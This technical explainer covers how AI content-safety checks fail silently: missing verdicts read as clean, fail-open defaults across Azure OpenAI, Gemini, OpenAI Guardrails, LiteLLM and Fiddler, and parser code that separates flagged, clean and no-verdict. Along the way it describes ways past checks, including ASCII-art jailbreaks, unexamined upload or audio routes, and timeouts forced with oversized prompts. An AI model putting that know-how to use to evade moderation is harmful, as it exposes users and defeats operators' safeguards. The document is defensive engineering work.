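# Silent guardrail failure: how safety checks report success without firing, and how to test that they work

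## How a safety check can report success without checking anything

A safety check, or guardrail, is a component of an AI product, separate from the main model, that examines a prompt, reply or action and can flag or block it. Some checks are small classifiers trained to recognise hate speech, sexual content or advice on self-harm. Others are general-purpose language models instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. The benchmark *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 such systems from 17 developers.

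A safety check's verdict on a piece of content is either flagged or clean. If the check's reply is empty, an error, cut off or unreadable, the verdict is missing. A silent failure happens when the surrounding system treats a missing verdict as clean and carries on. The engineers get no alarm, the user gets an answer, and the log may hold the same entry as it would for harmless content. It is also a silent failure when the check flags content but the rest of the system ignores the flag.

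### One request, from prompt to screen

Suppose someone types a question into a company's chat assistant, and the company's server sends it in a request to a model hosted on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that classifiers on this service examine both the prompt and the model's reply. The standard classifiers grade text in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) at four severity levels, from safe to high. If the input check flags the prompt at a level that the filter blocks, the request ends with an error. Otherwise the model writes its reply, the output check grades it the same way, and the text goes back to the company's server and then to the user.

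Other companies call a separate moderation service from their own code, once before the model runs and once after. The order of events is the same, but the company's programmers write the code that sends the text, waits for the answer and decides what to do with it, and any of those steps can go wrong.

Content can usually take more than one route, or path, through a product. Replies may stream to the screen a few words at a time. Users may upload files or speak instead of typing. An old version of the app may still call an API endpoint (a network address for requests) that the developers have forgotten. Agents, models that can operate other software, add further routes. Microsoft lists four points at which its Foundry platform can examine an agent's traffic: the user's input, the agent's proposed call to a tool, the content the tool returns, and the final output. Developers have to configure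 the check at each point where they want it.

### What a status of 200 means

These components exchange messages over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Every HTTP reply carries a three-digit status code, whose first digit gives the general result. The RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical specifications, issued the current standard in June 2022. A first digit of 4 means that the request was faulty, 5 that the server failed to fulfil a valid request, and 2 that the server "successfully received, understood, and accepted" the request. The ordinary success code is 200.

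A 200 status code from a moderation service means that the server received the request and answered it, not that the text inside was approved. Programs normally submit content with a POST request, for which the HTTP standard puts the result in the body of the reply, so a program must read the body to get the verdict. The standard also defines a success code, 202, for work that a server has accepted but not completed, and might never complete. A program that tests only whether the code begins with a 2 would count a 202 from a moderation service as a pass.

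Azure OpenAI returns an HTTP 400 status code when its filter flags a prompt. For replies, it returns a 200 whether the filter flagged the text, found it clean, or never examined it, so the status code alone doesn't show whether the filter checked a reply. When the filter does flag a reply, the finding appears in a separate field that gives the reason the text stopped.

### Four outcomes and two signals

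A call to a safety check can end in four ways, and careless software has only two words for them.

| Outcome | What happened | What careless software records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | The check examined the content and found harm | Flagged |
| Clean | The check examined the content and found no harm | Not flagged |
| Did not run | The check crashed, timed out or never received the call | Not flagged |
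| Ran on nothing | The check worked, but on an empty or wrong input | Not flagged |

It takes very little code to produce this. The following lines, in the programming language Python, send a message to a check and display the message unless the check flags it:

```python
try:
    result = check(message.get("text", ""))
except Exception:
    result = {}

if not result.get("flagged"):
    show(message)
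```

If the check finds nothing wrong, the result contains "flagged: false" and the message appears. If the check crashes, the error handler substitutes an empty result with no "flagged" entry. Python treats the missing entry much like a false one, so the message still appears. The check can also fail without crashing if the message stores its words in a field that isn't named "text", as could happen after an update to the message format. The program then finds no text, sends the check an empty string, gets back a correct "flagged: false" for that empty string, and displays the full message. None of these lines looks alarming in a code review, and the error handler has a sensible purpose, which is to keep the product running when a supplier has an outage.

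A check that runs on no data is the harder case to spot, because it did run and return a verdict. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) uses the working label "vacuous pass" for a success that a checker reports without having examined the thing in question. Hill had written a program that verifies research claims by recomputing the headline numbers from the underlying data files. An outside engineer submitted a bundle that claimed 9,999 results where the data held 3, and replaced the data file with a four-byte file containing the word "null". The verifier ran its recomputation on no data, found no mismatch, and printed PASS.

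Hill's verifier is not a content filter, and most of the measurements in the paper are Hill's own, on Hill's own software. But this forgery came from an outsider, and the weakness is an old one. The standard catalogue of software flaws has an entry for "failing open", which means falling back to a less secure state when something breaks. Hill also quotes IBM engineers who verified hardware designs by mathematical proof. In their first runs, typically 20% of the formulas were true for trivial reasons, which always pointed to a real problem. For example, a rule about requests is trivially true in a model where no request ever arrives. The 20% figure is for hardware, and there is no reason to expect the same share among content filters.

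### Silent failures, misses and jailbreaks

Harmful content can also get past a check that is running properly. The check examines the text and returns "clean" when it should have returned "flagged". Every classifier has some of these misses. The best system on the prompt-moderation part of BELLS-O detected 94.9% of the harmful prompts and missed about one in twenty, on a test set from which the researchers had removed borderline cases.

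A user can cause a miss on purpose with a jailbreak, which usually means rewriting a harmful request as a role-play, in code or in a foreign language until the check no longer recognises it. When Waibl and colleagues disguised harmful requests with ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters), 17 of the 19 systems they tried caught fewer than half. Still, all of those systems received the text and returned a verdict on it.

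Misses and silent failures need different remedies. Developers reduce misses with better training data, a larger model or a lower threshold for flagging. None of these fixes a silent failure, because the classifier never receives the text. Until someone repairs the fault, even a plainly worded request for something dangerous will pass, as will every other request on the same route. An attacker who notices that uploaded files go unexamined can put the request in a file instead of using a jailbreak.

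### The chain as a product

A safety check stops a harmful message only if a series of things all go right. Content has to reach the check, the check has to finish, the surrounding software has to read the verdict correctly, the classifier has to recognise the harm, and something has to act on the flag. The shares multiply:

share of harmful content stopped = share of traffic covered × share of checks that complete × share of verdicts read correctly × recall of the classifier × share of flags acted on

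Recall is the share of harmful items that a classifier flags, among those on which it gives a verdict. It is what benchmarks usually report as the detection rate. Take a system with a recall of 0.95, and let the other shares be 0.90, 0.98, 0.99 and 1. Of 1,000 harmful messages, this is how many survive each step on the way to a block:

| Step | Share | Harmful messages left, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
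| Traffic covered | 0.90 | 900 |
| Checks that complete | 0.98 | 882 |
| Verdicts read correctly | 0.99 | 873 |
| Recall of the classifier | 0.95 | 830 |
| Flags acted on | 1.00 | 830 |

The product is about 0.83. Someone who tested only the classifier would measure 0.95 and expect 50 harmful messages to get through. About 170 actually do, only 44 of them because of classifier errors. Improving the classifier from 0.95 to 0.99 would raise the product to about 0.86, while extending coverage from 0.90 to 0.99 instead would raise it to about 0.91.

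Only the recall in this example is based on measurements. The leading systems in BELLS-O detected between 93% and 96% of harmful content in the moderation tests. The other four shares are illustrative, and a team would have to measure its own. BELLS-O could not supply them because it excluded replies without a verdict from its detection rates and did not test real deployment traffic. That is a fair way to compare classifiers, but it measures only one of the five shares.

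The formula also requires each share to describe the harmful content that reached that step, and an average over all traffic may be a poor estimate of this. If 90% of all messages pass through a check but people with bad intentions favour the uncovered 10%, the true first factor is well below 0.90. The average also overstates the second factor if harmful requests tend to be long and long messages time out more often. Finally, the formula assumes that the system fails open, meaning it lets content through when the check breaks. A system that fails closed blocks the content, so an incomplete check lets no harmful message out, but it does stop innocent ones.

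Because the shares multiply, a single zero makes the whole product zero, whatever the others are. Each of the following happens or could happen in real software:

- Coverage is zero on a route that the check does not serve. Microsoft excludes prompts and replies that audio models such as Whisper process from its guardrail system, so on that route the recall of its classifiers is irrelevant.
- Correct reading is zero when software looks for the verdict in the wrong place. The researchers behind *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) took verdicts directly from the scores that a guard model gives to the labels "safe" and "unsafe" at one position in its output. One guard begins its answer with two line breaks. Reading at the first position, where neither label had any real probability, gave a block rate of zero for a guard that in fact blocks almost everything.
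- Action is zero when an operator has set the check to comment and not to block. A sample reply in Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* marks a passage of known source code as detected and, on the next line, as not filtered.

The guard with the two line breaks had excellent recall throughout. Someone who tested that model separately and read its answers correctly would have found nothing wrong with it.

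### Why a dead check looks like a quiet day

A total failure of a safety check is usually harder to notice than a partial one. Most of what people send to an ordinary chat product is harmless, so a working check returns "clean" most of the time. A check that has stopped working raises no flags, so the dashboard looks as it would on a day when nobody asked for anything dangerous, and such days do occur.

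A team could easily mistake the other signs of a silent failure for improvements, too. A check that fails immediately adds less delay than a working one, so the product may feel faster. A check that flags nothing also can't flag anything by mistake, so users stop complaining that the product refused to answer innocent questions.

Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, describes a case that lasted about two weeks. It involved a release gate, an automatic test that new code must pass before release, for a system that looks for faults in sensor data. On the recorded run, one of the databases lacked its initial setup, and every test that used it ended in an error. The gate ran neither of the two tests for false alarms and only six of the eight tests for consistency. It still reported PASS because it set aside the tests without a result and looked for violations only among the rest. With no false-alarm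 results left to check, it could find no violations there. According to Jeon, the only outward sign of trouble was the run's speed of 48 seconds, which looked healthy.

Jeon attributes the problem to a pass/fail signal that has to represent three states: passed, failed and unable to tell. Once the gate treated "unable to tell" as a failure, the next build failed on the same six of eight tests that the gate had been passing for two weeks. The account comes from one independent researcher, who anonymised the system, so outsiders cannot inspect it. Jeon also did not count the systems that turned out to be sound, so the account does not show how common such gates are. The argument for the mechanism does not depend on inspecting the system or having that count, because any rule that passes when it counts zero violations will also pass when it has examined zero cases.

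## Telling a clean verdict from a missing one

Azure OpenAI sends its replies as JSON, a text format in which every value has a name. Each text that the model generates comes with a field named `finish_reason`. It holds "stop" if the model reached a natural end, "length" if it ran out of room, and "content_filter" if the filter cut the text off. Microsoft publishes sample replies for a text that passed the filter, a text that the filter blocked, and a text that the filter never examined. Reduced to the fields that matter here, they look like this:

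```
Clean
{"text": "...", "finish_reason": "stop"}

Filtered
{"text": "...", "finish_reason": "content_filter"}

Unfiltered (the filter did not run)
{"text": "...", "finish_reason": "length",
 "content_filter_results": {
    "error": {"code": "content_filter_error",
              "message": "The contents are not filtered"}}}
```

All three arrive with status 200. The service returns the last one when the filter is down or can't finish in time. The request still completes, and as of April 2026 the error object is the only sign of the failure that Microsoft documents. Clean text and unexamined text can both have a `finish_reason` of "stop" or "length", so Microsoft advises developers to check `finish_reason` for blocked text and then check that `content_filter_results` contains no error.

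Microsoft uses "filtered" in two senses. Next to a category, `"filtered": false` means that a classifier examined the text and let it through. In the error message, "not filtered" means that nothing examined the text. A team that logs both cases as "not filtered" won't be able to tell them apart later.

A single request can also ask for several alternative texts, each with its own `finish_reason`. In one of Microsoft's samples, the value is "length" for the first text and "content_filter" for the second, so a program that reads only the first would miss the block.

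The clean sample contains no findings, and Microsoft explains that the reply omits moderation details when every text passes. A program that follows the advice therefore relies on the absence of an error object, which can go missing in several ways. The provider may rename the field, or a software library between the service and the program may discard fields it wasn't built to handle, leaving a reply identical to the clean one.

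### Replies that carry findings

Azure OpenAI can also return its findings for content that passes. Microsoft calls these annotations. An annotated clean reply has an entry for each of the four standard categories:

```
{"message": {"content": "..."}, "finish_reason": "stop",
 "content_filter_results": {
    "hate":      {"severity": "safe", "filtered": false},
    "sexual":    {"severity": "safe", "filtered": false},
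    "violence":  {"severity": "safe", "filtered": false},
    "self_harm": {"severity": "safe", "filtered": false}}}
```

If a route normally returns annotations, a reply without them is suspicious. Whether it returns them depends on the API version, which the developer's program specifies in each request. Microsoft says annotations are returned in all scenarios for every preview version since 2023-06-01-preview and for the stable version 2024-02-01.

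That seems to contradict the statement that a passing reply has no moderation details. The most likely explanation is that the statement is old. The clean sample has a timestamp from May 2022, a year before the first version on the annotation list, while the annotated sample has one from November 2023. Microsoft doesn't give this explanation, and both statements were still in its documentation in 2026.

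Later versions are less clear. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service REST API reference* listed 2024-10-21 as the latest stable version in March 2025, but the annotation list doesn't include it. The reference's sample replies have no filter fields, but they may be abridged, and their June 2023 timestamps predate the version they illustrate. In the newer v1 interface, the version label is optional and defaults to "v1", which isn't on the annotation list either.

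None of this proves that annotations are missing from those versions. A team can check quickly by sending a harmless message along each route, with the same version and settings as in production, and saving the reply, which shows the fields to expect on that route.

The expected fields also differ by check. The four standard categories have a severity level, while optional checks, such as the one for prompt attacks, report only whether they detected something and whether they filtered it. Groundedness, which tests whether a reply agrees with the documents supplied to the model, is available only for streamed replies, so its absence from a non-streamed reply is normal.

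### A blocklist that worked on prompts but not on replies

A developer ran into the missing-verdict problem in January 2025. In *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, a thread on a Microsoft forum, henry_coding101 (2025) wrote that the standard filter didn't recognise a Cantonese word for wrist-cutting. The developer therefore made a custom blocklist, a list of terms that the service should block whatever its classifiers find. Its one entry was a pattern that covered three ways of writing the word's first character.

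The blocklist worked on prompts. When a prompt contained the word, the service refused it and returned status 400, with an error showing that the blocklist had caught it. The same error rated the severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as "safe", so the classifiers had examined the word and missed it. The miss is less surprising given that Microsoft's *Content filtering* names only eight languages on which the company trained and tested the classifiers. The list includes Chinese but doesn't mention Cantonese separately, and Microsoft warns that quality may vary in other languages.

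Then the developer got a reply that contained the word, and it came through. Its relevant fields were:

```
{"finish_reason": "stop",
 "content_filter_results": {},
 "content_filter_result": {
    "error": {"message": "The contents are not filtered"}}}
```

The reply has an empty `content_filter_results` field and a separate `content_filter_result` field, without the final "s", that contains the error. Code written to the April 2026 documentation would read "stop" from `finish_reason`, check only the empty field for an error, and display the text.

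The reply was harmless. The model, GPT-4o mini, apparently failed to recognize the word, as the classifiers had, and explained it as a term for clapping one's hands. But the blocklist contained the word in exactly the form the reply used, so a working check would have caught it. The findings for the prompt in the same exchange were complete, with six entries, including one for the blocklist. The check had run on the input but not on the output, and a developer who tested the blocklist only on prompts would not have discovered this.

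In its October 2024 documentation, three months before the report, Microsoft told developers to look for the error in the singular field, and code that followed those instructions would have found it. Microsoft may have since changed the API as well as the documentation. If so, code written to the 2026 instructions works on today's replies, but code from 2024 no longer does. An older post under Microsoft's *content filter* topic still recommends the singular name, so a programmer searching for advice could end up using either name. Microsoft's 2024 samples also spell one category both "self-harm" and "self_harm", and a program that looks up only one spelling will miss the other.

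Nobody in the thread established why the output check failed. According to the title, the error "always" occurred, which doesn't sound like a brief outage. The answers contained only general troubleshooting advice, and one person complained that they read like the output of a language model.

An earlier report of such a reply appears in *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The reply, from January 2024, had the error in the singular field, an empty plural field and a `finish_reason` of "stop". The findings for the prompt were also empty, with no error beside them. The model had used 1,192 tokens (pieces of text), but the message was blank, so no unexamined text reached anyone in that case. Others in the thread had the same problem. Two threads are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that real programs have to handle an empty findings field.

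### How code turns nothing into a pass

Programmers rarely decide that a missing verdict should count as clean. It usually follows from a line that they wrote to stop the program from crashing. Here are three such lines in pseudocode:

```
# A default value
flagged = reply.get("flagged", default = False)

# A caught exception
try:
    flagged = run_check(text)
on any error:
    flagged = False

# A search for one word
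flagged = ("unsafe" in judge_reply)
```

The default value applies whenever the field is missing, whatever the reason. The exception handler catches timeouts, expired passwords and server faults, and returns the same result for them as for harmless text.

When a general-purpose language model acts as the check and is told to answer "safe" or "unsafe", the program often just searches the answer for the word "unsafe". An empty answer, an error message, a refusal to judge the text, and an answer that broke off too early all lack that word, so the text passes. Searching for "safe" instead is worse, because "unsafe" contains it and every flagged text would pass. The program should compare the whole answer with the two permitted words and treat anything else as no verdict.

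Official sample code can have the same weakness. A Microsoft .NET example for trying out the content filter sends a prompt and prints whatever comes back unless the call raises an exception. A flagged prompt raises one because the service returns a 400 status. A reply that the output filter never examined doesn't, so the program prints it. That is fine for an experiment, but in a product the same code would let every unexamined reply through.

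Google's *Safety and content filters* shows a blocked Gemini reply with ratings for four kinds of harm. Only the rating that caused the block has a field named `blocked`, so Google's Python sample code turns a missing `blocked` into "False". This is harmless as long as a rating exists, because the rating shows that the filter assessed the text. But if the list of ratings is empty, a check for blocked ratings also returns false, even though there is no rating to show that the filter assessed the text.

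### A parser with three results

A parser is the part of a program that interprets a reply. To handle missing verdicts it needs three possible results, and it should return "clean" only if it finds evidence that the check ran. The following Python function does this for one text from Azure OpenAI:

```python
GRADED = ["hate", "sexual", "violence", "self_harm"]
YES_NO = []   # add "custom_blocklists" if the team uses one
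LEVELS = ["safe", "low", "medium", "high"]
FLAG_AT = ["medium", "high"]

def read_verdict(item):
    results = item.get("content_filter_results")
    if not isinstance(results, dict):
        results = {}

    # One positive finding is enough to flag.
    if item.get("finish_reason") == "content_filter":
        return "flagged"
    for entry in results.values():
        if isinstance(entry, dict):
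            if entry.get("filtered") is True:
                return "flagged"
            if entry.get("severity") in FLAG_AT:
                return "flagged"

    # An error under either name means no verdict.
    if "error" in results:
        return "no verdict"
    if "error" in (item.get("content_filter_result") or {}):
        return "no verdict"

    # Clean needs a complete finding for every expected check.
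    for name in GRADED + YES_NO:
        entry = results.get(name)
        if not isinstance(entry, dict):
            return "no verdict"
        if entry.get("filtered") is not False:
            return "no verdict"
        if name in GRADED and entry.get("severity") not in LEVELS:
            return "no verdict"

    return "clean"
```

If the violence classifier, for example, finds something serious, the function calls the text harmful even if the findings for hate are missing. It calls a text clean only if every classifier has reported. It also flags medium and high severity when `filtered` is false, since an operator can set the service to report harm without blocking it. A team with a stricter or looser policy would change the levels in `FLAG_AT`.

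In the table below, "documented checks" means Microsoft's April 2026 advice to look at `finish_reason` and then for an error in the plural field.

| Reply | `finish_reason` only | Documented checks | Three-result parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, with findings | Pass | Pass | Clean |
| Clean, without findings | Pass | Pass | No verdict |
| Filtered | Block | Block | Flagged |
| Unfiltered, error in the plural field | Pass | Error found | No verdict |
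| The Cantonese reply of January 2025 | Pass | Pass | No verdict |

The parser handles the Cantonese reply correctly even without the lines that check for an error. The plural field is empty, so the search for "hate" fails and the function returns "no verdict". The main advantage of requiring evidence is that the programmer doesn't have to predict what a failure will look like or which field it will appear in.

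This approach can cause false alarms, as with the clean reply that has no findings. On a route where the API version returns no annotations, the parser would return "no verdict" for every harmless message. The team would notice this on the first day of testing, when every reply fails, and could switch to a version that returns findings. In a program with only two results, the same mismatch produces no symptom. Whether a product should block a text without a verdict is a separate decision, but the program can't apply any policy to missing verdicts until it can detect them.

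Even if the parser distinguishes clean verdicts from missing ones, the surrounding code can still treat a missing verdict as clean. Suppose it collects the verdicts for all the texts in a reply and uses Python's `all` function to check that every one is clean. If the reply contains no texts, the list of verdicts is empty, and `all` returns `True` for an empty list. The code should first confirm that it has as many verdicts as texts to display.

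The same applies to prompts, whose findings arrive in a separate list, `prompt_filter_results`. The function can also read the entries in this list. Microsoft describes the list as optional and says it covers "zero or more prompts", so the program has to treat an absent or empty list as no verdict. In a streamed reply, findings for different prompts may arrive at different times or out of order, so the program needs to match each finding to its prompt by number and wait until it has them all.

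The calling code must also handle flags that arrive outside a normal 200 reply. A status of 400 with the error code "content_filter" is a flag. A request that names a nonexistent filter configuration gets the code "InvalidContentFilterPolicy", which indicates a settings mistake and is not a finding about the text. If a program counts every error as a flag, a misspelled configuration name will look like many harmful prompts.

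Microsoft also describes flagged replies inconsistently. One page describes an error response for both flagged prompts and flagged replies, whereas the main documentation describes a 200 with "content_filter" as the finish reason. In the Responses API, another interface to the same models, a developer whose post appears under Microsoft's topic listing received the status "incomplete" with "content_filter" as the reason, and couldn't tell whether the prompt or the reply had caused it. Each interface therefore needs its own few lines of code to translate its responses into the three results.

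### Empty fields in Google's replies

A parser can't reuse one provider's rules for another. In the `generateContent` interface for Google's Gemini models, the `promptFeedback` field contains a reason if Google blocks the prompt. Google documents an empty object in this field as meaning that the prompt passed, but on Azure OpenAI an empty object appeared when a filter had not run.

Replies carry more information, at least when the filters are on. The filters rate the text for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, giving each a probability and a severity. In Google's sample of a blocked reply, the dangerous content rating has a probability score of about 0.95, the finish reason is "SAFETY", and the text is missing. A parser could require all four ratings before it returns "clean".

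Recent Gemini models often return no safety ratings. Each configurable filter has a threshold, and from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards the default is OFF, which means Google neither blocks replies with these filters nor returns their ratings. Filters against child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information remain active because customers can't configure them. A developer could easily overlook the OFF default, since the REST instructions on the same page still list "block medium and above" as the default threshold.

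A missing verdict can look like an ordinary success. In *Gemini API*, a community version of Google's safety tutorial, a program requests an ironic remark about people, and the reply ends with the finish reason "STOP". When the program prints the safety ratings, the output is "undefined", JavaScript's value for something that doesn't exist. The tutorial correctly explains that "STOP" means the request ran successfully, but "STOP" is not evidence that a configurable filter assessed the text.

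Like OFF, Google's BLOCK_NONE setting removes automatic blocking, but it returns the scores so that developers can apply their own rules. A parser can use those scores to tell a clean verdict from a missing one. For stable model versions, Google limits this setting to some users.

A parser that requires a numeric severity score could report "no verdict" for the most harmless texts. Google's Python sample prints a severity score of "None" for some categories with negligible severity, while its Go sample prints 0 for one such category, so the service may be leaving out scores of zero. It is safer to require the severity level, which both samples include.

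The newer Interactions interface gives a parser less information. Google's *Safety settings* says that a block on either the prompt or the reply produces a status of 400 and a code such as "safety". In a streamed reply the block arrives as an error event, and in a background task it sets the status to "failed", so a block is hard to overlook. For text that passes, however, the sample programs only print the output, and Google describes no ratings to go with it. The adjustable filters are also off by default here for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

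| Interface | Flagged reply | Examined and passed | Filter off or not running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | 200, finish reason "content_filter" | 200, with findings if the API version returns them | 200, with an error object under one of two names |
| Gemini, `generateContent` | Finish reason "SAFETY", with ratings | Text with ratings | With the filter off, text without ratings |
| Gemini, Interactions | 400 with an error code | Text | With the filter off, text |

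On the Interactions interface, a parser cannot tell the last two columns apart using the fields that Google describes. A team that needs a verdict for each text would have to set the thresholds explicitly and send the text to a separate moderation service that returns its findings.

Even a complete finding can come from a check that doesn't work. Microsoft's *32 questions with Azure AI Content Safety tags* includes one from a user whose groundedness check returned `"ungroundedDetected": false` every time, whatever text and source documents the user supplied. The cause could have been a fault in the service, a mistake in the request or a very weak detector. The field was present and its value was valid, so a three-result parser would have returned "clean" each time. The user noticed the problem only after trying texts that should have produced a different result.

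## Choosing what happens when the check itself breaks

When a program detects that a safety check has returned no verdict, it must either let the content through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Many teams leave this choice to the default in the library or gateway they install. Azure OpenAI, for instance, fails open by default.

### Six common faults

A check can break in many ways while the rest of the product keeps running. These six look quite different to the program that called the check:

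| Fault | What the calling program sees | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No reply before the deadline, then an exception | Some, often the long ones |
| Exhausted quota | Status 429 | Most or all, until the quota resets |
| Expired key | Status 401 or 403 | All, until someone replaces the key |
| Wrong model name | An error from the model's provider | All, from the moment of the settings change |
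| Missing dependency (a software package that nobody installed) | An exception inside the program, before it sends anything | All, on every machine with the faulty installation |
| Unreadable output | Status 200 and a body that the program can't interpret | Some, or all after a format change |

Timeouts usually affect only a few requests, but an expired key disables the check completely until someone fixes it. The fix takes minutes in a product that fails closed, because nothing works and users complain, but it can take weeks in one that fails open, because requests still go through.

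### What the software does by default

OpenAI Guardrails is a library that adds configurable checks to OpenAI's programming tools. Sometimes a check can't run, for example because its settings name a model that doesn't exist. OpenAI's *Quickstart* explains that the library then returns `tripwire_triggered=False` and carries on. That field is true when a check flags text, so a check that fails to run gives the same value there as one that finds the text harmless. OpenAI's *Runtime* describes this default as treating execution errors "as safe". Developers can set `raise_guardrail_errors=True` to get an exception instead. OpenAI labelled version 0.2.1 of the Python package a preview, so the default could change.

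The library does keep a record of the fault. OpenAI's *Types* lists two further fields in each result, `execution_failed` and `original_exception`. A team can therefore keep the default and still tell a clean verdict from a missing one:

```python
def read_guardrail(result):
    if result.tripwire_triggered:
        return "flagged"
    if result.execution_failed:
        return "no verdict"
    return "clean"
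```

The `execution_failed` field is false unless code sets it to true. If a team's custom check catches its own errors without setting the field, the function above will return "clean" whenever the check breaks. In strict mode, a broken check would crash the sample program in the *Quickstart*, which catches only the exception for a triggered tripwire. A product needs another handler that blocks the request and shows the user a sensible message.

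OpenAI's default lets a request through when the check breaks. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe", and a guardrail library described in Mend's *Error handling* uses the term the same way. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security architecture for language models, uses "fail-safe" to mean that the system blocks the request. Two engineers could agree that a check must be fail-safe and then build opposite things, so a specification should use "fail open" or "fail closed" instead.

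LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that forwards an application's requests to models from many providers. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* lets any supplier plug a check into it, and by default the gateway blocks the request if the check fails. Two settings can change this:

- `unreachable_fallback` applies when the gateway can't reach the check, which includes network errors, timeouts and the status codes 502, 503 and 504. The default is `fail_closed`.
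- `fail_on_error` applies to any error at all, including a reply that the gateway can't interpret. The default is `true`, which blocks the request.

LiteLLM warns that setting `fail_on_error` to `false` bypasses the check completely whenever the check itself breaks, although the gateway still blocks a request if the check returns a valid decision to block it.

LiteLLM's integrations with particular suppliers don't all follow this default. In LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, `fail_open` is true by default. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*, which covers a Palo Alto Networks service, defaults to "block", and LiteLLM also blocks by default with the PromptGuard service. A team that switches suppliers within the same gateway can therefore reverse its policy without noticing. The value `true` also has opposite effects in different settings, since `fail_open: true` lets content through while `block_on_error: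 true` stops it.

The default can also differ for the same service, such as Google's screening service, Model Armor. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that the platform skips the screening and continues if Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, and acknowledges that this can expose unscreened prompts and replies. According to LiteLLM's *Model Armor*, however, the LiteLLM gateway blocks attachments by default if Model Armor returns an error while scanning them.

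At least one developer has switched its default from failing open to failing closed. Penserai's *LLM Guardrails* documents Acteon, a gateway that can ask a language model to judge an action before carrying it out. Acteon failed open up to version 0.1.x. Penserai then changed the default, reasoning that people who turn on a safety check expect the gateway to block an action if the check didn't run.

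| Software | Setting | Default | If the check breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Guardrails library | `raise_guardrail_errors` | `False` | Passes |
| LiteLLM, generic API | `unreachable_fallback` | `fail_closed` | Blocks |
| LiteLLM, generic API | `fail_on_error` | `true` | Blocks |
| LiteLLM with Gray Swan Cygnal | `fail_open` | `true` | Passes |
| LiteLLM with Prisma AIRS | `fallback_on_error` | `block` | Blocks |
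| LiteLLM with PromptGuard | `block_on_error` | `true` | Blocks |
| Google Cloud, Model Armor on its own platform | No setting described | | Passes |
| Penserai's Acteon | `fail_open` | `false` | Blocks |

Some of these products distinguish between a supplier's outage and a customer's mistake. Google's platform continues through an outage, but in blocking mode it still reports permission and quota problems. Prisma AIRS always blocks the request when there is a configuration error, even if the team has chosen to let content through during outages. This distinction is sensible because an outage usually ends without the customer doing anything, but a wrong key keeps causing errors until the customer replaces it.

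NeuralTrust, a supplier of AI security tools, makes no such distinction. Its `fail_open` setting covers every reply with a status other than 200, including 401, 403 and 429, so an expired key would let all traffic through unexamined. NeuralTrust's sample code replaces the failed reply with the status "allow" and an empty list of findings. It logs a warning that it did not inspect the traffic, but the rest of the program receives only the "allow".

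### Why one switch is not enough

Fiddler's checks for passwords, keys and personal data plug into LiteLLM's generic interface. In July 2026, Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* described two settings with opposite defaults. By default, LiteLLM's `unreachable_fallback` blocks the request if the gateway can't reach Fiddler's service, while Fiddler's own `failure_mode` lets the request through if the service is reachable but a detector inside it fails.

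Suppose LiteLLM sends a prompt to Fiddler, and Fiddler's service passes it to a detection model that hangs. After 12 seconds, the default deadline, the service stops waiting. With `failure_mode` set to open, it sends LiteLLM a status of 200 and this body:

```
{"action": "NONE"}
```

Fiddler sends the same reply for a harmless prompt, so LiteLLM treats it as a valid answer, doesn't apply its own failure settings, and forwards the prompt to the model. A team that had read only LiteLLM's documentation would believe its check failed closed. If `failure_mode` is set to closed, Fiddler replies "BLOCKED" instead, and LiteLLM stops the request.

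Neither program can cover both faults alone, because LiteLLM can't detect what happens inside Fiddler's service, and Fiddler can't return a block instruction when LiteLLM can't reach it. Which switch applies to a slow detector depends on which deadline is shorter. If LiteLLM waits 5 seconds, as in one of its sample configurations, it times out before Fiddler does and treats the service as unreachable. If it waits 20 seconds, Fiddler's deadline expires first and `failure_mode` applies.

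By late 2026, Fiddler had added a third control to those it described, LiteLLM's `fail_on_error`, which covers unreadable replies and other error codes. LiteLLM lets the request through if either of its own two settings allows it. Fiddler also warns that LiteLLM versions below 1.91.0 accept `fail_on_error` without an error but ignore it. LiteLLM describes blocking as its earlier behaviour, so a team that chose to fail open on an old version will probably discover during an outage that its product is blocking everything.

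Fiddler recommends setting all three controls to block and says no request can then bypass scanning. That can only be true of requests the gateway sends to the check. API7's gateway, for example, runs no checks on its file routes, regardless of its `fail_open` setting.

### What each policy costs

A hypothetical product receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its safety check times out on 0.5% of all requests, or about 5,000 a day. If harmful requests time out as often as harmless ones, failing open lets through about one unchecked harmful request every two days, while failing closed blocks about 5,000 harmless requests a day.

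| Situation | Fail open: harmful requests unchecked per day | Fail closed: harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts strike at random | 0.5 | About 5,000 |
| Harmful requests are 20 times as likely to time out | 10 | About 5,000 |
| Attackers can cause a timeout whenever they like | 100 | About 5,000 |
| The key has expired | 100 | 999,900 |

For comparison, a working classifier with a recall of 0.95 misses about five of the 100 harmful requests. Random timeouts add little to that, but timeouts that affect harmful requests more often let through about twice as many as the classifier misses. Not every unchecked request leads to harm, because the model may refuse to answer or a separate check may catch the reply.

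There are good reasons to expect the second or third row rather than the first. Penserai points out that an attacker may be able to force a timeout with an oversized prompt, or with text that leads the judging model into a long chain of reasoning. A long input can also escape a check without causing a timeout. Fiddler scans at most 50,000 characters per request by default, and with `failure_mode` set to open, it leaves any text messages beyond that limit unscanned. Because it skips whole messages instead of truncating them, a single 60,000-character message would presumably not be scanned at all.

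To choose between the policies, a team can compare the harm from one unchecked request with the cost of blocking harmless ones. In the first row, failing closed blocks about 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. In the second, it blocks about 500. The timeout rate has no effect on this ratio, because doubling it doubles both numbers. What matters is the share of harmful content among the requests on which the check failed:

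harmless requests blocked per harmful request stopped = (1 − h) / h

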